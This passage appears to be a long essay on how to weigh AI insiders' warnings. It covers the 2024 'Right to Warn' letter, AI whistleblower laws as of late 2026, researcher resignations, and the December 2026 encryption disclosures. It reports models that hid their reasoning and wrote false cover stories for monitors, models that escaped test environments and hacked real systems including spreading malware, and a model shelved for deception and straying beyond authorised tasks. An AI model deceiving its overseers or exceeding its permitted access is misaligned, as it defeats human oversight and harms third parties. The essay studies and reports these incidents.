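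The signer who had not worried about losing equity thought these confidentiality duties restrained criticism more than the exit agreement did. They also listed softer pressures, such as the risk of losing research collaborations or making life harder for friends still at the company, and a wish to be seen as a neutral expert. So outsiders should not read much into the silence of former AI staff, even where no exit agreement applies.

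### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had all left OpenAI, Ramana Kumar had left DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked there. The other six were anonymous, including all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

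The signatories listed dangers ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction, and noted that AI companies had acknowledged such risks themselves. Their main complaint was that companies knew a great deal about their systems' abilities and safeguards but had little duty to share it, while confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks did not involve breaking the law.

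They asked AI companies to do four things:

- drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop using vested equity to punish it
- set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body
- let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about a risk after other routes have failed

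The letter did not name an incident, an AI system or a broken promise. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, complained about this in *The Open Letter*. He had expected an account of the dangers but found an argument about paperwork. He thought that people who feared for the world should speak up whatever the consequences for themselves. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was more sympathetic but also found little substance in the charges. It noted that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in an accompanying New York Times article. He said some staff thought that Microsoft had not tested a new GPT-4 model properly before adding it to Bing, which Microsoft denied.

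Microsoft later changed its account, telling the newspaper that Bing had run a small test using an early version of the model, and that the safety board it shared with OpenAI had not reviewed the test beforehand. The most checkable claim any signatory made that day therefore had a real basis, but the lapse was fairly modest and provides little evidence about the larger dangers in the letter.

The signatories replied that the critics had misunderstood the letter's purpose. Hilton cited OpenAI's published framework for testing dangerous abilities, which he thought was well drafted. He said that if the company gave its staff too little time to run the tests, the public would not find out, and an employee who noticed could report it only to the company. Nanda wrote that he had signed even though he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* collects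 both statements.

Hammond was right that the letter contained almost no evidence about how dangerous the companies' work was. Nanda's statement confirms that at least one of the thirteen signatories wasn't raising an alarm, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many people were. But the lack of evidence is a weak objection to the letter's request for safer ways to report concerns. The signatories could perhaps have been more specific without revealing secrets, for instance by naming the public commitments they doubted the companies would keep.

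Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that the fourth request would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they saw fit, and that product teams would then stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. If so, the people most likely to warn the public would know less. Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered that colleagues included her in launch discussions even though they knew she might delay the launch. Mowshowitz supported the first three requests but thought the fourth went too far.

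Saunders answered part of this in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. In his example, an employee reports a concern anonymously, gets no reply within the 30 days the company has allowed itself, and only then talks to a journalist, revealing as little as possible. He also hoped the independent body would be credible enough to announce that it had received several confidential concerns and thought a company was behaving irresponsibly on a named issue. The warning would still be vague, but it would come from an organisation that had compared several reports and did not stand to gain from any of them.

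In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. The SEC has taken no public action. Anthropic, another AI company, also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements that summer and said it would not enforce the old ones.

### The law in December 2026

Legislators have since addressed some of the letter's complaints. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the three states with laws on the most advanced AI models. The table compares the rules for insiders in California, New York and the European Union with those in a bill before the US Congress.

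| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | Who may receive it | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees who handle the risk of serious AI incidents; for breaches of law, all employees | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of law | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Yearly summaries, due to start by 1 January 2027 |
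| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, alongside older labour law | Employees, former employees and contractors, under the labour law | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Managers and public bodies | No summaries of insiders' reports |
| EU whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Staff, contractors, former staff and job applicants; also relatives and colleagues at risk of retaliation | A breach of the AI Act | The company, national authorities, the EU's AI Office | Insiders may go public themselves in some cases |
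| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a security weakness, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Managers, federal agencies, Congress | No publication required |

California's law comes closest to what the letter's signatories wanted because it protects some reports about dangers that are legal, but the danger must be very large. Under the definitions on FindLaw, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The AI model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that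 a risk of 49 deaths would not seem to qualify, and neither would a cyberattack that a person had told the model to carry out. An employee who has seen one alarming test result may not know whether the risk meets this threshold.

The group that can report such dangers is also small. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed it. LawAI thinks the law's wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to safety, but a court could read it more narrowly. The group excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

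SB 53 would have done little for Kokotajlo. He worried about the company's general direction, which is hard to describe as a specific danger, and he wanted to be free to tell the public. The law forbids contracts that stop covered employees from going to the attorney general or the other listed recipients. It does not itself forbid a contract that stops them from criticising the company in public, so OpenAI's old non-disparagement term could survive in a narrower form.

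The law's most useful provision for outsiders may be its ban on false statements. Large developers may not make materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, and the law protects any employee who reports such a claim to the authorities. For example, an employee could report a company that falsely published "we completed all our safety tests". But the report goes to the attorney general, not to the people who read the claim. A commenter on the LessWrong post about OpenAI had favoured a public version of this idea, credited to someone called Paul, in which a company would mark certain statements as open to challenge and display employees' anonymous objections beside them.

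The statute on FindLaw also requires the developer to run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and show the reports to its directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for companies with revenue above $500 million, though an employee can also sue. LawAI adds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law.

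The public will see very little of these reports, which are exempt from public records requests under the bill text published by Sidley. Fisher Phillips lists the attorney general's yearly summaries among the duties that begin by 1 January 2027. If the summaries gave only a count of reports, it would be hard to interpret. Ten reports might concern ten separate dangers, or they might come from ten employees worried about the same one. A count of zero might mean only that employees did not trust the channel.

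New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Legislators dropped the whistleblower section of an earlier draft, so insiders there depend on the state's general labour law. That law is in some ways broader than California's, because it covers contractors and, as LawAI points out, dangers of significant harm to even one person.

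In Europe, the AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. Insiders can use it anonymously and still receive questions and updates. The directive is the only one of these laws that can protect someone who goes to the press. The insider must normally have reported to the authorities first and seen no adequate action within three months, or in some cases six. They can go public at once if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that the authorities would not deal with the matter properly. This is close to the letter's fourth request. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer in San Francisco could report to the AI Office but might find it hard to enforce the protection against an American employer.

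Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. It would override contracts that waive an employee's right to report, let whistleblowers take their cases to federal court instead of private arbitration, and award double back pay. It would also settle a question Tech Policy Press raised about SB 53, whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority". Congress had still not passed the bill in August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged legislators to widen it. None of the four measures pays for tips as the SEC's reward programme does.

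These laws should slightly change how outsiders judge a vague warning from an AI company's employee. In 2024, having nobody to tell was often a good reason for going public without details. A covered employee in California can now give the details to the attorney general and tell the public only that they have done so, much as Wyden points to classified letters. A warning accompanied by such a report deserves modestly more weight than one without, because the employee has given the claim to someone who can investigate it. It doesn't deserve much more, since filing takes little effort and the attorney general may never confirm that a report exists.

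### Advice without handing over secrets

An insider who has seen something worrying may not know whether it is dangerous, whether the law covers it or whether a contract forbids mentioning it. Asking a friend outside the company could break the contract. AIWI offers confidential, anonymous help from a network of experts and directs people to free legal advice. Through its Third Opinion service, an insider can ask a general question that reveals no confidential information. For example, an engineer might ask whether a certain kind of test failure is normal without naming the model or describing the result. The Signals Network, a charity that supports whistleblowers, and the Tech Worker Handbook, a free online guide, also help people who are deciding whether to speak.

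Such advice could make public warnings more reliable. In the earlier example, 5% of all cases involve a real problem, and insiders warn in half of those cases and in a tenth of the others. If advice halved the false alarms without reducing the true ones, the probability that an insider's warning was right would rise from 21% to 34%. Advice could also discourage some true warnings, particularly if it came from a cautious lawyer, which would cancel part of the gain.

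There is little public evidence of how much people use these services. AIWI's history of the OpenAI case describes the help on offer but does not give the number of users. The clearest example of an adviser at work is Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who approached Kokotajlo after the Vox report and represented the group behind the letter without charge.

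## AI researchers' public warnings in 2026

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other crises. According to Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Sharma also wrote that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma did not say what anyone had set aside.

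On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had spent about three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training an AI model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and "gambling with our lives". Such an AI would far exceed human ability and could design its own successors. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) counted 169 million views within five days, compared with about one million for Sharma's letter.

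Coxon explained the charge in his other posts, reproduced in Queally (2026). He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives sound calmer in public than in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to win the race because they did not trust anyone else to win it. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies, but thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving AI models.

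In interviews he was much milder about Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had worked there for just four months and had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would have to "cut corners" later if the race continued. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of the two and said that today's AI does not threaten civilisation. When TIME asked what he had seen that made him leave, he said that it was no single breakthrough. He had concluded that "things are speeding up" and that "they're not under control" (interview reprinted in The Bhutanese, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*).

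These answers change the meaning of the first post. "Neither company is acting responsibly" sounds like an allegation of misconduct, and someone who read only that post could reasonably have assumed Coxon had witnessed some. He seems to have meant that joining the race is irresponsible however carefully a company behaves.

Two researchers who still worked at Anthropic quickly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), wrote that "Jacob is correct" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and that the risk from present models was low. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause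 human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

### Which claims an outsider could check

The three researchers' claims include reports of what people inside the companies believe, predictions about the future, and statements about what the companies or their models have done.

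| Claim | Kind | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers believe AI could kill everyone (all three) | Belief | Partly, from signed statements |
| Executives are more afraid in private (Coxon) | Belief | No, unless private remarks leak |
| Senior staff are more concerned (Marks) | Belief | Only with a survey inside the companies |
| AI will soon be able to "hack anything" (Coxon) | Forecast | Later, but "soon" has no date |
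| Chance of extinction above 10% within a decade (Hubinger) | Forecast | Hardly at all |
| Neither company acts responsibly (Coxon) | Conduct | It depends on the standard |
| Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence (Hubinger) | Conduct | Partly, since Anthropic could publish one |
| Models from several developers hacked real companies (Marks) | Conduct | Yes, from the developers' own reports |

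The first claim has the best support, but it was the least new. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for ways to slow development deliberately, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Hubinger's reply supports a slightly weaker claim than Coxon's, because his decade runs to 2036, while Coxon's ends around 2030.

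Hubinger's 10% is almost impossible to test. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will only slightly favour a sceptic who was nearly certain of survival over Hubinger, who gave it a probability of up to 90%. The statement that Anthropic has no plan is more useful to an outsider, because Hubinger would very probably know of a plan if one existed, and his employer could have contradicted him. Amodei instead told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", as paddo records.

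Outsiders can also partly check the charge of racing. On the day of Coxon's posts, OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a much more powerful model on 28 August, according to Nolan. But both companies had paused some work after security incidents that summer, so the evidence on their conduct was mixed.

The warnings' huge audience adds nothing to the evidence for them. Lichtenberg points to research on cascades, in which people come to believe a claim because they keep hearing it, and notes that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. In this case the public was already angry about data centres and alarmed by the summer's incidents.

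### The complaint that he gave no evidence

In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon shared no screenshots, emails or examples of leaders ignoring a danger. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and expected "terrible policy" to follow. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he was "not revealing non-public information" about their practices.

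Krietzberg was right, and Coxon came close to conceding it in his own defence. He told TIME that the label "doomer" makes no sense to anyone who has read "the public statements of the CEOs". If his case rests on public facts, outsiders should judge it by those facts, and his former job adds only a little to it. Coxon never claimed to have secret evidence, so the missing screenshots do not suggest that he was hiding weak evidence, as Grossman's reasoning about silent sellers would otherwise imply. By his own account, he had no breach at Anthropic to expose. Publishing internal emails would probably also have broken the confidentiality terms that AI companies usually have their staff sign.

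Forlini was less fair in complaining that Coxon failed to say what anyone should do. Coxon's posts mention agreements between companies and a temporary ban, and he told TIME that the leading companies should at least agree not to speed up the use of AI to build better AI. Forlini did see one benefit in the vagueness, since other worried researchers might speak up if they did not feel they had to prove their case first. That would probably produce more true warnings but also more mistaken ones, so each warning would be weaker evidence.

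Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon feared advanced AI before he joined either company, through his links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people rank AI among the gravest dangers. If Coxon would have given the same warning whatever he saw inside, the warning is close to neutral in Milgrom's sense. But people with a prior fear can still learn from experience. Coxon worked on these models for three years before deciding to leave, and moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. His history is a good reason to doubt that inside knowledge first made him afraid, but he had not claimed that it did.

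### The share sale and the forfeited equity

When Coxon posted, Anthropic was preparing its initial public offering. Nolan reported that it hoped to list as early as mid-October at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was preparing an offering of its own. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, noted that the extinction debate had returned just as these offerings approached. Investors may be attracted to a product described as powerful enough to end humanity. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, critics also suspect the companies of inviting regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals.

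Amodei had already responded to the general charge in August. He wrote that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised, "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing" (Fortune, 2026). This mostly changes the subject. Coxon had a better reply. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because he left after four months and Anthropic's staff must stay six before any of their equity vests.

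He did keep his equity in OpenAI, so he could still profit if fear of AI made investors keener on the whole industry. But his posts were harsher about OpenAI than about Anthropic, which does not fit with trying to promote OpenAI's shares. His reply also does not apply to Hubinger and Marks, who still worked for a company about to go public. The best answer in their case is Hubinger's statement that the company has no plan for controlling its future products. An employee trying to raise the share price would be unlikely to announce that.

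Leaving two months early meets Spence's test for a costly signal fairly well. A person who only wanted attention could have waited, collected the shares and then posted the same words. The signal is weaker if his OpenAI equity made the loss easy to bear, or if he expected the publicity to help him in a new career. He told TIME he hoped to work on explaining to the public what AI will do to the world. Even so, the forfeited equity is good evidence that he meant what he wrote.

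The equity Coxon forfeited shows how strongly he objected to taking part in the race but, like any costly signal, it does not show that he was right about the danger. Some people who stayed also thought the danger was real. Hubinger puts the risk above 10% and stayed. Coxon told TIME that many colleagues agreed with him about the risks but had accepted that the race would go on without them, so he differed from them mainly over whether to take part.

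### More than two dozen unnamed sources

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article of 24 November, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed anyone could safely release their companies' strongest internal models. The report relied on more than two dozen unnamed people who knew about the internal debates. They said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests". The most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

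These claims are more specific than Coxon's because they describe test results. An outsider still cannot check them without knowing which model failed which test and how often.

Two dozen people may also amount to far fewer independent witnesses. Employees of one company read the same internal reports, talk to the same colleagues and hear about the same alarming test. Some of the sources worked outside both companies, and may have been repeating what insiders had told them. Statisticians have a formula for such overlap. If *n* people each estimate a danger and their errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent people:

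n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty-five sources with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about three independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.1, to about seven. At 0.3, finding more sources hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 3.3.

The two companies train different models, so if people at each had separately seen the same problem, that would be much stronger evidence than if two groups at one company had. But reporters tend to find, and hear from, the most worried employees, so outsiders can't tell from the number of sources what share of the staff agrees. The July letter is better evidence of how widespread the concern is, because its signatories can at least be counted.

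The accounts are also less consistent than they seem. In September, Marks wrote that concern rises with seniority, and Coxon wrote that executives are privately afraid. In November, several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. All three could be true if executives are frightened but keep going, or if Marks meant senior researchers. Outsiders cannot tell whether either explanation is right, and that matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the people in charge.

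One part of the report has strong public support. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can check the proof without seeing the model, so it is public evidence of the model's abilities, though not of whether anyone can control the model.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. Neither company disputed in its reply that the models were hard to control. A company with reassuring test results would have gained by mentioning them, so the lack of a denial supports the report. It does so only slightly, because companies often avoid discussing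 unreleased products and a flat denial would have invited demands for proof.

### How much more insiders know

In September, Axios called the researchers' warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but argued that ignoring people who see unreleased models would be reckless. The strength of that argument depends on how much those people know that outsiders do not.

In *How useful is the information you get*, a post written with Anders before the summer's incidents, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, tried to estimate the value of inside information. He guesses that the private information an employee of a leading AI company has today is about as useful as knowing everything he himself will know about AI 2.5 months from now. Employees he asked gave similar answers, though he is not very sure of the figure.

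The gap is that small partly because companies were releasing models soon after testing them, and because models that anyone can download reveal a lot about how training works. It was larger when OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and when it kept a model called o1 secret for ten months. Employees' biggest advantage over outsiders is knowing how their company trains models to behave, what goes wrong and how far they can trust their managers. But even employees see only some of their company's secrets, and they often know about competitors only through rumour. Buck and Anders mention hearing gossip about one company from friends at another. This is another reason not to treat Anthropic's and OpenAI's employees as fully independent sources.

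Shlegeris talks to AI researchers all the time, so the gap is wider for most of the public. The 2.5-month figure also measures how useful the information is, so some secrets may stay hidden for longer.

Even a gap several times as wide could hardly explain why one person expects extinction within a few years and another finds the idea absurd. Most of that disagreement must come from how they interpret facts both could know. A 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts also suggests this. The typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when the question was about losing control of AI, as Nolan notes. These researchers gave figures close to Hubinger's without having seen any 2026 model, although the survey set no ten-year limit.

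Shlegeris expected the gap to shrink at first, as competition forced companies to release models faster, and later to grow. If one company's AI starts to speed up the company's research, that company may pull so far ahead that it no longer needs to release its best models. It may also sell finished applications that reveal less about the model underneath, and its staff may stop gossiping. Faster progress would also mean that outsiders who are 2.5 months behind miss more. If the employees in the November report are right, the gap has already begun to grow for a different reason: companies are holding back models they cannot make safe enough. Insiders' warnings would then deserve more weight, but outsiders would be less able to check them.

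### What became public

A later event confirms part of a warning, rather than merely fitting it, if the event would have been much less likely had that part been false, and if the speaker had not taken that part from the news. Coxon's remark that things were speeding up does well on this test because METR, an outside evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that progress at the company had accelerated.

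The best-known security incidents were already public when Coxon posted his warning. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that both companies paused some evaluations. The incidents are evidence that AI can be hard to control, but they cannot confirm Coxon's warning, because he cited the Hugging Face attack as one of his reasons for it.

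On 9 September Anthropic published a fuller assessment, which Gonzales summarises. Anthropic described a fourth incident and admitted that it had been too confident in saying that the models mistook real systems for part of a simulation. The models had discounted signs that they were on the real internet and had carried on despite the possibility of harm. In one case a model uploaded malicious software that ended up on 15 outside systems. This fits Coxon's claim that the technology is not under control. Anyone who relied on Anthropic's first account would have been too reassured.

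The assessment also shows that Marks was a little imprecise in describing models that "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments". OpenAI's models did this, but Claude did not need to, because Anthropic had connected its tests to the internet by mistake. When researchers plainly told the model behind the malicious upload that it was affecting the real internet, it mostly stopped.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra came closer to confirming a warning. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. A named official had therefore acknowledged a case of what Axios's unnamed sources described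 two months later. Her statement confirms that one such model existed, but some of those sources may have meant this model, so it does not show that the problem was more widespread. The news fits Coxon's fear that companies cannot reliably control what they build, but OpenAI gave up a release in the middle of a race instead of cutting corners.

Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents".

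The delay supports Coxon's report about what people at Anthropic believe, because a company that invented its fears for marketing would be unlikely to delay for six weeks because of them. It does not confirm that insiders were hiding a disaster. That conclusion requires Amodei's denial to be false, and California now forbids large AI developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. Coxon's posts may not have caused the delay, since Anthropic had announced temporary changes of pace before he resigned, as Fortune (2026) reported on 2 September.

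The delay is also weak evidence against Coxon's forecast that competition would push Anthropic into skipping safety steps, though the pressure may grow. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's plans a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so the delay can be a real sacrifice for Anthropic and still barely reduce the danger Coxon described.

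## The encryption warnings of December 2026

In the first days of December 2026, US officials, technology executives and a British agency warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet, but refused to say which methods were affected. The AI researchers who spoke out that autumn were mostly describing what might happen later, whereas this warning concerned existing mathematics that a cryptographer could have checked if shown it.

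Public-key encryption lets strangers exchange secrets over an open network. Each person publishes one key and keeps a matching one private, and working out the private key requires solving a mathematical problem believed to be very hard. For RSA, the oldest method still in wide use, this usually means finding the two large prime numbers that someone multiplied together. For elliptic curves, a newer and more efficient method, it means finding how many times someone repeated a step along a curve, given only the start and the end. Nobody had proved that either problem is hard. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that people trust RSA because mathematicians have studied factoring for about 350 years. In September, Pimpale (2026) had warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might overturn such assumptions.

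A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has built, could solve both problems. In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, released *post-quantum* standards, replacements designed to resist such a machine. The main ones rely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

### From rumour to joint statement

According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the speculation peaked in the last week of November, when people claimed that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, a 55-year-old problem with large implications for encryption. The idea wasn't absurd, because AI models had become remarkably good at hard mathematics, but outsiders had only rumours as evidence.

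On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published four papers describing a theoretical quantum attack on lattice problems. Bellovin wrote that using it would take a quantum computer larger than the universe. Anthropic said the results have no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

The same day, The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes the report, in which Chen's examples include factoring, the problem behind elliptic curves, and lattice problems. An outsider could infer that OpenAI's managers thought a break was possible, but could not tell which kind of encryption was in danger, because the examples covered all the main kinds of public-key encryption.

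On Wednesday 2 December the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. It said AI companies had told the government about "recent discoveries" that affected some of the encryption in use today. The headline of Shao (2026), *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems*, paired the warning with Anthropic's papers, and many readers must have assumed the two were connected.

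A careful reader could already doubt that. The NSA was urging operators to move quickly to lattice-based standards, which it would be unlikely to do if the discovery had weakened them. It also referred to "companies" in the plural, although only Anthropic had published anything. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported both clues that day.

Also on 2 December, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office issued a calmer statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Late that night, eight companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, urged organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption "as soon as possible" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

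Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, another of the eight, went further on X. "Yes, we were briefed on something," he wrote. "Yes, it's a big deal." When someone asked what was affected, he answered, "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." When someone else asked whether RSA-2048, a version common in online finance, had been cracked, he replied, "There are things worse than that." He later deleted that reply, according to *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026). By about 2 a.m. he was writing that "we're not doomed" and that there was time before anyone released the techniques.

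Prince's posts are good evidence that he had been told something, but his tone changed so much within a few hours that they are poor evidence of how serious it was. He had also made alarming remarks before, such as "Short Bitcoin?" in response to Microsoft's announcement of a quantum chip in February 2025.

On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He said it concerned algorithms in current use and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). This settled the question Shao's headline had raised.

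Britain had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels rather than making it independently. But anyone with the details of a mathematical attack can check them without trusting whoever supplied them. If British cryptographers saw the method and not just a summary, their agreement is stronger evidence than Senator Warner's support for Wyden's CIA letter, since Warner could only read what the same agencies had told both senators.

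The Financial Times reported the same day that research by AI companies was behind the warning and that this research had not broken RSA-2048. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the companies' role. In a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), they said that researchers testing unreleased models had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies did not say whether they had found the same weakness. They had consulted the government on what to disclose, so their statement and the NSA's are not independent accounts.

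By then outsiders had good reason to believe the discovery was real, because the finders and two governments all said so, but they still didn't know how serious it was. Johnson (2026) pointed out on 6 December, in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, that nobody had named the affected standards or said whether the discovery weakened them or broke them completely.

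### Whether the statements conflict

Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that people read the NSA's text as anything from "All cryptography is broken" to "Everything is fine". The wording of the main statements explains some of the confusion.

| Speaker | Words | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, 2 December | "immediately accelerate" the switch | When anyone could use the discoveries |
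| Three US agencies, 2 December | no "immediate and widespread threat" | A threat that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but later |
| Prince, 2 December | "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" | Whether the discovery weakens both, or both simply need replacing |
| Whitehouse, 3 December | "there is no immediate threat" | A later threat |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | not "an immediate threat to the public" | A threat to governments, or a later one |

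Read literally, these statements don't contradict one another. The NSA was describing how soon to start work, and the calmer statements describe how soon the danger arrives. The two dates can be far apart because spies record encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later. Suppose an organisation needs four years to replace its encryption, and its messages must stay secret for ten. Messages sent just before the switch must stay secret until year 14, so an attack that first works in year 13 would still expose them. Bellovin points out that the NSA, unlike most people, has secrets to keep for 75 years or more.

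*What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) suggests that the phrase "immediate and widespread" could describe an attack that already works but that few organisations could afford. Whitehouse's remark that the threat would remain "the domain of national security" fits that reading. But his flat denial of an immediate threat fits it less well, and officials may have chosen "and" without thinking about it.

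Some news reports made the conflict look worse. The NSA had called the discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", a "significant threat". *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026), a Reuters story in The Korea Herald, applied the phrase to the discoveries alone. Futurism ran the headline "NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols", but the NSA had not said that.

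### Guesses about which method is weak

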